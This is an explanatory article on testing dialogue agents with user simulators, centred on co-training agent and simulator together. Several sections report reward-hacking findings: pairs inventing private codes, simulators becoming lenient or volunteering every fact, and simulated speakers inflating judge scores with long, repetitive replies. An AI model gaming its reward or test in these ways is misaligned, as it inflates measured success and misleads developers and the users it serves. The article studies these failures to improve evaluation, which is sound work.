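# Evaluating a dialogue agent with the simulated user it was trained with: how the score misleads and which safeguards help

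## How simulated users train and test dialogue agents

A dialogue agent is a program that helps someone do a task through conversation, such as booking a hotel room, changing a flight or editing an essay. To train or test an agent, developers need someone for it to talk to. People are slow and expensive, so developers often use a user simulator, a program that plays the user. The same simulator can be used for both training and testing.

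An agent trained with a simulator can become good at dealing with it without becoming good at dealing with people. This problem may be worse under co-training, in which developers update both the agent and the simulator on the conversations between them. The two can then adapt to each other, and if they are paired again in a test, the agent's score will reflect that adaptation as well as any real skill.

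### One hotel booking

Suppose a simulator plays a traveller whose goal is to find a moderately priced hotel in the north of Cambridge with free parking, for two people and three nights from Friday, and to get its postcode. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) divides such a goal into constraints, which the user can state, and requests, which are facts the user wants from the agent. Only the simulator is given the goal at the start, so the agent has to find it out through the dialogue.

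The conversation proceeds in turns, each a single message from one side. The simulator opens by asking for a moderately priced hotel in the north but doesn't mention the parking. The agent searches its database, finds several matches and asks whether the traveller needs parking. The simulator replies that the traveller does, and that it has to be free. A few turns later, once the agent has the dates, it writes a booking into the database and reports a reference number. The simulator asks for the postcode, gets it, and sends a signal that ends the conversation.

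Developers usually train agents on such conversations by reinforcement learning, which means letting the agent try things and strengthening whatever earned a reward. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the standard formulation. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ (roughly, the conversation so far), takes an action aₜ (a reply or a database call), receives a reward rₜ and moves to the state sₜ₊₁. The agent's policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

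V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ = s ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for a correct booking and γ is 0.95, a booking made at the agent's sixth action is worth about 0.77 from the starting point (0.95⁵), and one made at the tenth about 0.63.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) trains the agent on all its messages using a single reward at the end of the conversation, but does so rather crudely. As *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the trainer runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the hotel booking succeed, the average is 0.25, and each success gets a credit of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every turn of a conversation receives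 the same credit, so if the booking succeeds, a sensible question about parking and a pointless repeated search both become more likely, as does any habit that merely suited this particular simulator.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out that the user is the agent's environment, because the user's reaction, given the conversation so far and the agent's latest reply, determines the next state. Replacing a person with a simulator therefore changes the environment in which the agent learns.

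### What the scores measure

Task success here means that the user's actual goal was met. Developers usually cannot observe this directly at scale, so they compute a proxy for it.

The oldest of the common scores come from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations across seven domains, including hotels, in which crowd workers played both the customer and the system. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) defines the inform rate as the share of conversations in which the last hotel (or train, or restaurant) the system offered meets the user's constraints. The success rate is the share in which the system also mentioned every fact the user needed, such as the postcode. As worded, both conditions concern the hotel and the facts about it, so a conversation that booked the wrong nights could still count as a success.

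Scoring scripts differ in how they apply these definitions. When several hotels match the agent's search, some scripts pick one at random and check it against the goal, while others accept any overlap between the search results and the correct set. Nekvinda and Dušek re-scored 13 systems and concluded that the systems' published figures were not directly comparable.

These scripts also used fixed transcripts. The agent always replied to the recorded history, regardless of what it had said in its previous turn, and could lose points for naming the hotel one turn earlier or later than the human in the transcript had. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) attributes lower scores to this mismatch, and reports that one model's success rate was 85.4% on transcripts and 91% in live conversation with a simulator.

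Two newer scores are more common for agents built on large language models. One is a judge score, where a language model reads the conversation and grades it. Suh and colleagues had two models each give a whole number from 0 to 10 and used the average as the training reward. The judges' input included the user's underlying intent, which the agent could not see, so their scores could at least reflect whether the agent had addressed it.

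An outcome check instead measures results outside the conversation. In Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent earns the reward only if the final database is identical to the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information. For the hotel booking, the database would need exactly one new reservation, with the right hotel, nights and guests, and the agent's messages would need to include the postcode. The method works only if the goal permits a single correct result, so Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous instructions. They also concede that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could make the right booking but break the rules by not asking the customer to confirm it first, and it would still get full marks.

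### Four ways to build a simulated user

The first simulators for dialogue agents followed hand-written rules, and the most durable rule-based design is the agenda. Li and colleagues' simulator, built for booking cinema tickets, keeps a stack of things still to say or ask. In the hotel case, the stack might hold the area, the price, the parking and the request for a postcode. When the agent asks about dates, a rule puts the dates on top of the stack and the simulator sends them next. When the agent says it is ready to book, another rule checks that the stack is empty and the constraints are satisfied. The simulator can also drop a detail from a message or change its value, to imitate an agent that mishears. Hand-written rules are feasible here because the goals in such tasks can more or less be listed, as Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Recent Advances and Challenges in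 Task-oriented Dialog Systems*. A developer can read the rules to see why the simulated user acted as it did, but somebody has to write new ones for each kind of task.

Simulated users trained on recorded conversations don't need hand-written rules. The simplest ones estimate how likely each user action is after each system action, and later ones use neural networks that take in the whole conversation. Both kinds need many recordings, and *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that the neural ones are harder to interpret than agenda-based ones.

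Large language models can simulate users without hand-written rules or recorded dialogues. In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the user, following a paragraph of instructions that the agent cannot see. One such paragraph describes a customer who wants to return a water bottle, is in debt and sad, and writes very briefly. Prompting of this kind is now the dominant method, and its characteristic fault is that the simulated users communicate too well. Developers train language models to be clear, complete and cooperative, and the models tend to stay that way when they play a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) even found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants made worse simulators.

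Naous and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model, that is, trained it further, on what real users had typed. They wrote a short summary of the user's intent for each of 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT, then trained the model to produce the user's side, including the decision to stop. By their measure of variety, 94.6% of the words in its opening messages were distinct, compared with 94.0% for real people and 74.4% for a prompted GPT-4o. When GPT-4o solved coding and mathematics problems for a simulated user, it scored 74.6% with a prompted model as the user and 57.4% with the fine-tuned one. The lower score doesn't by itself show that the fine-tuned simulator is more realistic, since a simulator that garbled the problems would also lower the score. But the agent was the same in both tests, so the 17-point difference shows how much a score can depend on the simulator.

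The older designs are still in use. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, mix a rule-based user with a language model because the rules give control over what the user reveals and when. In the runs they analysed, each supplied the user in about half of the training conversations.

### Why not use people?

Researchers usually simulate users because it costs less than recruiting people. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compares simulators with 909 real conversations, reports that simulated evaluation costs 3% as much as human evaluation, with a rank correlation above 0.7 between the two sets of ratings for its best simulators. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, add that comparisons with real users are difficult to repeat. With simulated users, Yao and colleagues could repeat a task many times, which a human volunteer would not do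 in the same frame of mind, and measure how often an agent succeeded every time. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight of eight tries.

Developers train agents with simulated users mainly because training takes so many conversations. Cai and colleagues list batches of 64 tasks with five conversations each, and describe runs of 624 steps on a programming benchmark. If every step used a full batch, each run would take about 200,000 conversations, many of them with an agent that still performed poorly. Recorded conversations are no substitute because the user's replies stay the same when the agent tries something new.

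### How far a test can depend on training

Most of this work can't use people for testing, so researchers have to choose which simulator to test with and how closely related it should be to the one used in training. There are roughly four degrees of relatedness.

An independent simulator is the furthest removed from the training simulator, since it played no part in training and comes from a different source. Cai and colleagues train by default with a simulator built on a Llama model and test with GPT-4o-mini. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents with one frozen simulator, whose parameters no longer change, and tests them with nine user models that they did not encounter in training.

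The test simulator may be new to the agent but share its data or base model with the one used in training. The main simulators in Suh and colleagues' experiment, both prompted and fine-tuned, start from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the agents start from smaller models of the same family. An agent that moves from one of these simulators to another may therefore meet a user similar to the one it trained with. Shared data can be just as much of a problem. Nekvinda and Dušek found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals in MultiWOZ also occur in its training or validation portions.

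It is now more common to use the same frozen simulator for both training and testing. In Bao and colleagues' main experiments, which include hotel bookings, one open-weight OpenAI model plays the user in both. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on a single language model as typical of the field. If the frozen simulator in the hotel example always volunteers its dates in its second message, the agent never needs to ask for them. It may therefore never learn to ask, and it will score well until it meets a traveller who waits for the question. An outcome check would miss this problem, because the bookings made with this simulator are correct. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a more serious problem, in which an agent trained with a simulator that agrees too readily learns to seek its approval instead of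 finishing the task.

However, an agent does not always do better with the simulator it was trained with. In an exploratory comparison, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a smaller simulator and another with a larger one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, each did better with the other simulator.

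Co-training, in which the simulator and the agent learn together, is the closest relation between the two and the central case here. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) is one example. Kwan and colleagues trace the idea in task-oriented dialogue back to a 2017 system by Liu and Lane, who alternated between updating the agent's policy and the user's policy. When the simulator is frozen, only the agent can learn bad habits. Under co-training, the simulator may also learn to give its dates unprompted because the agent never asks for them, and both programs are rewarded.

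Cai and colleagues saw something close to this in their training logs. In their system, which resembles co-training, a coding agent edits the simulator's rules while the dialogue agent learns. After one edit made the simulated user volunteer facts more often, a measure of success rose while the share of turns with a question fell from 40% to 26%. The coding agent undid the edit. This is the pattern to worry about, although it was observed only once, in one run without a control.

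An agent's matched score is its score with the simulator it was trained with, and its crossed score is its score with any other simulator. Co-training is a problem for evaluation when developers report only the matched score. It may even improve the agent. Yu and colleagues propose training the agent jointly with a population of changing simulators so that it cannot adapt to just one, and they report gains of up to 14% with simulators not used in training.

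### An old worry

Simulated users predate language models. In 2005 Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, complained that researchers were training agents on simulated users whose realism hardly anyone had measured. They fitted three statistical simulators to 90% of a set of 697 recorded conversations between people and four telephone systems for booking flights, hotels and hire cars.

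Their first test gave each simulator the start of a real conversation and compared its next move with what the person did next. On conversations not used in training, 40% of the best simulator's actions matched something in the real reply, and it reproduced 33% of the real users' actions. The figures for the crudest simulator were 18% and 22%. They acknowledged that no score on this test would prove a simulator realistic, since a person might reasonably have said something else.

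Schatzmann and colleagues also had each simulator hold 150 conversations and compared the overall statistics with those of real conversations. Simple counts were enough to tell the two apart. The simulated conversations varied too little in length and contained too few of the unintelligible or unexpected remarks that real callers make. The two better simulators also reached their goals more often than real callers did, though they took longer, perhaps because real people hang up when a conversation drags. Part of the difference may come from the booking system, because the four original systems were unavailable and the researchers had to write a substitute. They allowed for this by treating the spread of the statistics across the four original systems as the target range.

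They also saw that such comparisons can be gamed. If real conversations last n turns on average, a simulator that always ends the conversation after n turns gets a perfect score for average length, even if its conversations are nonsense.

Eleven years later, Li and colleagues extended this point to the agent. They warned that an agent trained with a simulator that was itself learned from data can easily learn the simulator's errors and loopholes and make failed conversations look successful, so that its measured quality is "misleadingly high". They considered hand-written rules safer. An agent can presumably learn the loopholes in those too, but a developer can read the rules and look for them.

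## Why joint training can raise the score without raising task success

Li and colleagues warned that an agent can learn the loopholes of a fixed simulator. When the simulator is also trained, the two can create new loopholes, and their score can rise while the agent gets no better at booking hotels for people.

### Two gaps between the score and success with people

Following Bernard and Balog (2024), who in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* set out what simulators are supposed to achieve, let M(agent, simulator) be the measured score of a pair. Let S(agent, partner) be the agent's rate of task success with a given partner. Both run from 0 to 100%. A developer who wants to know S(agent, people) but measures M(agent, simulator) makes an error of

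M(agent, simulator) − S(agent, people) = [M(agent, simulator) − S(agent, simulator)] + [S(agent, simulator) − S(agent, people)].

The right-hand side only subtracts S(agent, simulator) and adds it back, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is the scoring gap, which is positive when the score counts failed conversations as successes. The second is the partner gap, which is positive when the simulator is easier to serve than people are.

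Suppose a judge passes 90% of an agent's simulated hotel bookings, the correct booking is in the database in 80% of those conversations, and 65% of real travellers get the booking they wanted. The scoring gap, between the judge and the database, is 10 points. The partner gap, between simulated and real users, is 15 points, so the score is 25 points too high. Either gap can also be negative, so a score can be right by accident, for example when a judge that rejects some correct bookings offsets a simulator that is easier to serve than real travellers.

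*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes a similar split for any agent that learns in an imperfect model of its environment, dividing the error into a part from wrong transitions (here, the user's replies) and a part from wrong rewards. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a version in which the transition part also depends on how sharply the agent's behaviour changes when its situation changes slightly. That proof assumes a deterministic environment, which a user is not, but the same concern applies to dialogue agents. An agent that treats "cheap" and "inexpensive" very differently will probably suffer more from a simulator with slightly wrong wording.

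Rearranging the equation shows what co-training looks for:

M(agent, simulator) = S(agent, people) + scoring gap + partner gap.

An increase in any of the three terms raises the score by the same amount. An update to the agent can change all three, but an update to the simulator cannot change S(agent, people), because people never talk to the simulator. So if the agent stays the same and a simulator update raises the score, the entire increase is in the gap. Such an update may still help later, if the agent learns something useful from the changed simulator, but M alone cannot distinguish it from an update that only made the test easier.

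Picking the pair with the highest score also favours large gaps. Suppose a developer trains 100 pairs, and success with people and the total gap vary independently among them, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring pair will score about 18 points above the mean, and about half of that lead will come from a larger-than-average gap. If the gap has a standard deviation of 15 points instead, it will account for nine tenths of the lead. Without other evidence, the developer should still pick the highest-scoring pair, but shouldn't treat its score as a reliable estimate of its success with people.

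### Three pairs that score 100%

Suppose a hotel database has four price bands and the simulator has four words for them. If each band has its own word, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible codes. When the agent and the simulator settle on the same code, the agent finds the right band every time and the pair scores 100%, whichever code it is. With a new partner whose code is chosen at random, each word has a one in four chance of meaning the same band to both, so the agent finds the right band 25% of the time on average. The success rate varies widely between partners, since 9 of the 24 codes match the agent's on no words, 8 match on one, 6 on two, and 1 on all four.

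One of those 24 codes is the way people use the words. If the simulator is frozen and uses the words as people do, the agent can score 100% only with that code. If the two are trained together, they can score 100% with any of the 24 codes as long as they both use the same one, but only one of those codes works with people. A real agent has fewer codes open to it, because a language model starts from ordinary English and is unlikely to swap "cheap" and "expensive". It could still attach private meanings to less obvious things, such as the order in which the simulator mentions its needs. Agents trained together have invented codes in experiments.

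In the next pair, the user is easier and the booking requires three facts that only the user knows, say the dates, the number of guests and whether they need parking. The simulator learns to volunteer all three in its first message, so the agent never learns to ask and the pair succeeds every time. If real people volunteer each fact independently with probability 0.7, the agent gets everything it needs in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of conversations. If people who mention one fact also tend to mention the others, success is more frequent, reaching 70% when everyone mentions either all three or none.

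The agent stops asking because asking adds little when the simulator already volunteers most facts. Suppose that for each fact the agent asks with probability p and the simulator volunteers it with probability q. The pair obtains the fact with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so increasing p raises success in proportion to 1 − q. If the simulator volunteers 90% of the time, learning to ask helps a tenth as much as it would with a user who never volunteers anything, and if the simulator always volunteers, it doesn't help at all. The same holds in reverse, so whichever program improves first reduces what the other gains by improving.

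Co-training could therefore just as well produce an agent that asks about everything and a simulator that volunteers nothing. That agent would do well with people, and its success rate with the simulator would also be 100%. But the usual discounting of later rewards favours a simulator that says everything at once. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, each extra question the agent asks multiplies the reward for a successful booking by 0.95.

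In the last pair, the simulated user is lenient. The score is the simulator's own report of satisfaction, and the simulator learns to accept any offer and report that it is satisfied. The agent can then always offer the first hotel in the database. If that hotel suits one goal in ten, the pair scores 100% but task success is 10%. Real travellers would refuse the wrong hotels, and if the agent has nothing else to offer, its success with them is also 10%.

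| Pair | Score in training | Task success with the simulator | Task success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 100% | 100% | 25% on average |
| Easier user | 100% | 100% | 34.3% |
| Lenient user | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A perfect outcome check makes M equal to S(agent, simulator), which removes only the scoring gap. The lenient pair's score falls from 100% to 10%, so the developer sees the problem. The other two pairs still score 100% because their bookings are correct. If the developer also uses the check as the training reward, leniency no longer raises the reward, but the private code and the easier user raise it as much as before.

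Prompted simulators have some of these faults before any co-training. *ARGUS* (2026) found that the simulated user had broken its instructions in 48.1% to 60.6% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, depending on the simulator. Some users gave away key information early, and others agreed to any compromise once the agent got into difficulty. *ARGUS*'s own simulator reduced the share to 33.6%. These figures count every success that contained a violation, including some that the agent would have achieved anyway. Even so, co-training could produce an easier user just by rewarding violations that are already common.

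### What a realistic simulator guarantees

If a simulator's replies are close to people's, the partner gap can't be arbitrarily large. The standard measure of closeness here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of replies. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they have no reply in common. Suppose that at each of T turns, whatever has happened so far, the simulator's replies and people's replies differ by at most e. Then for any fixed agent,

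|S(agent, simulator) − S(agent, people)| ≤ T × e.

With 10 turns and e = 0.03, the success rate could be up to 30 percentage points lower with people than with the simulator. To see why, suppose the agent holds one conversation with the simulator and another with a person, both with the same goal. As long as the two conversations are identical, we can pair their random choices so that the next replies also match with probability at least 1 − e. The chance that the conversations diverge at one of the T turns is therefore at most T × e, and if they never diverge, they end the same way. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves a general version of this result, known as the simulation lemma.

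Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that adding up the per-turn errors overstates the possible gap, because probability that has already diverged cannot diverge again. The two conversations overlap by at least (1 − e)ᵀ after T turns. For 10 turns at an error of 0.03, that is about 74%, so the gap is at most 26 points, not 30. The difference is larger in long conversations. At 50 turns, the simple bound allows a meaningless gap of 150 points, while the tighter one allows 78.

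The bound can't be tightened without more information about the users. Suppose an agent always makes the correct booking at the end of the tenth turn, the simulator always stays to the end, and people have a 3% chance of hanging up at each turn. The agent then succeeds 100% of the time with the simulator and 74% with people, exactly the gap the bound allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training the simulator differently, because a better proof won't help.

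*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* gives a bound that grows with the square of the number of turns, T, because it adds up a reward at every turn. The largest possible total reward also grows with T, so the error as a share of that total again grows roughly in proportion to T. The linear bound applies to the paper's own experiments, where the agent receives a single reward at the end.

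All of these guarantees depend on e, which is hard to measure. Bernard and Balog note that researchers can't directly observe how real users choose what to do, so they have to compare samples of conversations. With free text, even two people with the same goal will rarely type the same sentence, so comparing exact wording would put e close to 1 and make the bound useless. Researchers can group replies by meaning instead, but then the bound holds only if the agent treats all wordings of the same meaning alike, which an agent with a private code does not do.

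The bound also concerns this particular agent's conversations. A developer might compare the simulator with recordings of people talking to last year's agent and find e = 0.03. But if the new agent asks odd questions that the old one never asked, the developer doesn't know how people would answer them or how far the simulator's answers would differ.

### Why co-training weakens the guarantee

Even with a frozen simulator, the guarantee is weaker for choosing an agent than for testing one. Lobel and Parr show that picking the agent that scores best in an imperfect model can cause a loss twice as large as the evaluation error. In the ten-turn case, the simulator might underrate the agent that is best with people by 26 points and overrate another by 26. The developer could then choose an agent that does about 52 points worse with people than the best one.

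Joint training changes e. Suppose the simulator starts at e = 0.03 and each update changes its replies by at most 0.001 in total variation at any turn. After 100 updates, e could reach 0.13, which would raise the largest possible gap over ten turns from 26 points to 75. This is the worst case, and the simulator might instead move closer to how people reply. But a reward based on M encourages that only when it raises the score, and the simulator can raise the score more reliably by volunteering every fact.

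A realism test run before training is therefore out of date by the end of training. The developer would have to measure e again with the final simulator, in conversations with the final agent.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. It describes a regulator, here the developer, who has a true goal but can act only on a metric.

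In the regressional variant, a regulator who selects for a high metric also selects for the error in it. The developer who picks the highest-scoring of 100 pairs does this. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable whenever the metric is inexact. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law doesn't seem to have been about this. The objection seems fair, because in the example of the 100 pairs the relation between score and success was imperfect from the start and did not break down later.

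The extremal variant occurs when selection leads into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The easier user fits the extremal variant well. When simulators leave out some facts, agents that score higher are usually better at asking, which also helps them with people, but once a simulator leaves out nothing, the score no longer depends on asking. The private code fits less well. It does take the pair away from ordinary English, where being understood by the simulator and being understood by people go together, but the code is not an extreme value of anything, because training settled on one of 24 equally good options.

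In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters the grades, and a simulator that reports satisfaction regardless of the booking does much the same. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), offers a test for this variant: the problem should disappear if one only looks for cases with a high metric, without causing them. If untrained simulators' reports are mostly accurate, selecting the conversations they report as satisfactory would turn up mostly correct bookings. But Manheim and Garrabrant add that the grading example assumes the teacher is the regulator. Here the simulator, not the developer, alters the grades, which moves the lenient user towards the last variant.

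That variant is adversarial Goodhart, in which someone else responds to the metric for their own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects", named after the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, the rewarded party finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as constant, and changes it. This describes co-training well, since the developer rewards both programs for successful bookings and the simulator changes how much information it volunteers or how easily it is satisfied. The adversarial label fits less well in that neither program needs goals of its own or any knowledge of the test. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful.

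Experiments may not separate the variants of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which trained language models against a learned score, says that causal Goodhart would probably look much like regressional Goodhart in its results. It left out deliberate manipulation because its models were too weak for it, and says the results might not apply to stronger models.

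*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when further optimisation of the metric is useless for the goal, and strong when it does damage. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal, and that optimisation can be harmful when very large discrepancies are not rare enough. The lenient user is a weak case if the agent never knew how to find the right hotel. The easier user is a strong case if the agent used to ask for missing facts and then stopped, since its success with people falls from 100% to 34.3%. The proofs don't transfer directly, because they concern a metric pushed towards its limit and a success rate stops at 100%. But they suggest that a developer should worry less about a simulator's typical error than about the few pairs with enormous gaps between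 metric and goal, because training is likely to reach those pairs.

### When joint training need not mislead

If the simulator stays close to human behaviour throughout training, in the conversations that the current agent produces, the bound applies at every step and the partner gap stays limited. One way to help with this is not to reward the simulator for the agent's success. *MIMESIS* rewards the simulator for the quality of the simulated user and the agent for its own performance, so making the agent's work easy does not raise the simulator's reward. It also finishes training the simulator before the agent starts, so it is not strictly co-training.

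*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* also fits its simulator to recorded conversations and then freezes it. In conversational mathematics, an agent trained with an ordinary prompted simulator reached 89.3% accuracy, and one trained with the fitted simulator reached 91.5%. The difference was larger in document editing, measured by word overlap with a target text. Training with the prompted simulator lowered the agent's score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with the fitted simulator raised it to 34.6. However, a larger language model played the users in the recorded conversations, so the experiment supports fitting a simulator to a better simulator and is only indirect evidence about fitting one to people.

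Training a simulator to score well on a measure of human likeness can also make that measure unreliable, an example of Goodhart's law. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewarded a simulator for producing conversations that a discriminator classified as real. A discriminator is a model that tries to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. When the researchers trained the discriminator only once, the simulator learned to exploit the discriminator's flaws, and the simulated conversations became easier to tell from real ones. Retraining the discriminator as the simulator changed prevented this.

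In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the judge was a small language model, and simulated speakers learned to get high scores from it by writing very long replies, repeating recent turns and giving several alternative answers in parentheses. Filters stopped some of these tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All the tricks were less effective when the judge was a stronger model that was not used in training.

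That last result points to the other condition, a success measure and a test partner that neither program can influence. Checking outcomes against a goal the developer fixed in advance addresses the scoring gap to the extent that the check is accurate. A test partner from outside the training loop has not learned the pair's private code and does not become more generous as training goes on. A partner gap may remain, but the training has not directly optimised for a larger one. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the same reason for setting aside test data, which is that a second measure can give a fair estimate after the first has been optimised, provided their errors are independent.

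It is difficult to make a test simulator independent of the one used in training, since two simulators built on the same language model may share the same faults. Checking the outcome of the task doesn't remove the need for an independent simulator. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents adapted to a simulator's predictable phrasing even though their reward came from the final state of a database.

The simulator used for testing need not be the one that is best for training. Bernard and Balog argue that the two uses have different aims. A training simulator should behave as users do, while an evaluation simulator should produce nearly the same score as users would, keeping |M(agent, people) − M(agent, simulator)| below some tolerance. Ranking agents correctly isn't enough. In their illustration, two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator puts them at 5% and 80%, another at 15%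 and 25%. Both simulators rank the agents correctly, but only the second is very useful for predicting performance.

One study tested whether simulators that behave more like the reference users also estimate an agent's success rate more accurately. It used five conversational agents and five simulated personalities, such as "impatient and critical". For each agent, it ranked four simulators by how similar their behaviour was to the reference users', using two similarity measures, and then by how accurately they estimated the agent's success rate. The correlation between the rankings was negative in 60% of the comparisons. In one case the order reversed completely. The simulator whose conversations were most like the reference users' misjudged the success rate by about 80 points, and the least similar one misjudged it by 8.

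This is weak evidence about real users. Most of the conversations had no success labels, so Bernard and Balog generated them with a formula whose weights they admit are somewhat arbitrary. The formula also used the simulated user's patience and attitude, which the similarity measures left out, so the design itself caused some of the disagreement. The results also don't contradict the T × e bound, which applies when outcomes depend only on the conversation and guarantees little unless the replies are nearly identical. But their distinction doesn't depend on the experiment, because a simulated traveller could match real ones in vocabulary, patience and length of conversation and still volunteer too much information.

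## Experiments that trained the agent and the simulator together

Researchers who train an agent and a simulator together usually report that the pair's success rate went up. To interpret that increase, readers need to know which simulator played the user in the tests before and after training. If the simulator changed too, the two scores come from different tests.

### Early systems

Researchers were training dialogue agents together before large language models existed. In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2017) trained two small neural networks to hold conversations about finding a restaurant. Each network chose from a fixed list of actions, such as confirming the type of food, and templates turned the actions into sentences. The networks were first trained separately on recorded conversations, then trained through conversations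 with each other. Liu and Lane updated one network for 100 conversations while keeping the other fixed, then swapped them.

After each turn, a scoring function compared the agent's estimate of the user's goal with the true goal, and both networks received the improvement in score since the previous turn as their reward. If the user wants Italian food in the north, the agent is rewarded for working out "north", and the simulator receives the same reward for conveying it. This reward does not discourage the simulator from stating the whole goal at once.

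Liu and Lane counted a conversation as successful if the agent's estimate matched the user's whole goal and the agent had supplied every fact the user asked for. The supervised pair, which had learned only from the recordings, succeeded 35.3% of the time. Training just the agent raised this to about 50%. Training both raised it to 61.1% with one learning algorithm and 64.7% with another. But the agent-only runs used the supervised simulator as the test user, while the joint runs used a simulator that had learned from the same reward as the agent. The extra 11 to 14 points are the combined effect of changing the agent and the test user, and the published figures don't separate the two.

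Liu and Lane knew that the two networks might end up "exploiting the game". At test time they therefore had the simulator draw its actions at random from its learned probabilities, so that it would not always make the move that suited the agent best, while the agent took its most probable action. This only helps if the simulator's probabilities stay spread out. Liu and Lane noticed that, of the two algorithms, the one with the higher success rate tended to concentrate those probabilities on fewer actions.

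Two years later, *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) cited their method and warned that joint training might lead to the two agents "exploiting the task". *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) still trained the agent and the simulated user together, and divided the reward by role.

In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) extended co-training to the seven domains of MultiWOZ, with both the agent and the simulator producing free text. After supervised training, they updated both programs on every simulated conversation and compared two kinds of reward. The first was shared and depended on whether the conversation succeeded, with a small penalty for each turn. The second scored each program separately at each turn. The agent earned points for asking about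 something new, finding a suitable hotel or answering correctly, and the simulator earned points for giving new information, requesting new facts or answering the agent's questions. An agent trained with the second reward is probably less likely to stop asking questions, because asking earns points even when the simulator would have volunteered the answer.

The two programs also shared a context encoder, the part of the network that summarises the conversation so far, and each passed its summary to the other. The encoder received what the two had said but not the user's goal, so sharing it didn't reveal the goal to the agent. However, an adjustment made for one program could also change the other's summary of the conversation, which makes it harder to attribute a gain to either.

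After supervised training, the agent and simulator succeeded on 58.0% of 1,000 test goals. With a shared reward, further training raised this to 70.7% when only the agent was trained and 71.6% when both were. With separate rewards, success reached 70.3% with only the agent trained and 73.0% with both. Most of the gain came from training the agent, and joint training added about 1 to 3 points. That addition could be due to chance, because the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 2 points if each rate comes from 1,000 conversations.

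Tseng and colleagues also tested the agent on recorded conversations in which people had written the user's side. Its success rate rose from 66.7% after supervised training to 73.5% after joint training with separate rewards. An easier simulator can't explain that gain, since the test didn't use one. But the comparison didn't include an agent trained with a frozen simulator, so it shows that reinforcement learning helped without showing whether updating the simulator contributed.

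Finally, 14 assessors read 400 of the conversations between agent and simulator, comparing those from before and after reinforcement learning. They judged the later agent more successful in 74% of comparisons, the later simulator more like a human user in 70.5%, and the later conversation more natural and efficient in 79%. This is good evidence that the pair had not begun producing gibberish. It is weaker evidence that the agent is useful, because the assessors never talked to it. If the simulated traveller states every requirement in the first message, the conversation goes smoothly, but assessors can't see how the agent would have responded had the traveller left something out.

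The simulator became easier to serve. In experiments where the agent and simulator had to adapt to a new domain from 300 conversations, reinforcement learning reduced how often the simulator failed to answer the agent from 47.3% to 32.6%, and how often it repeated itself from 10.1% to 1.5%. Both changes may well have also made it more realistic, since people usually answer more than half of the questions they are asked. A higher score with a co-trained simulator can therefore mean either that the simulator has lost faults that real users never had, or that it has become easier to serve than real users.

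### A pair tested with other partners

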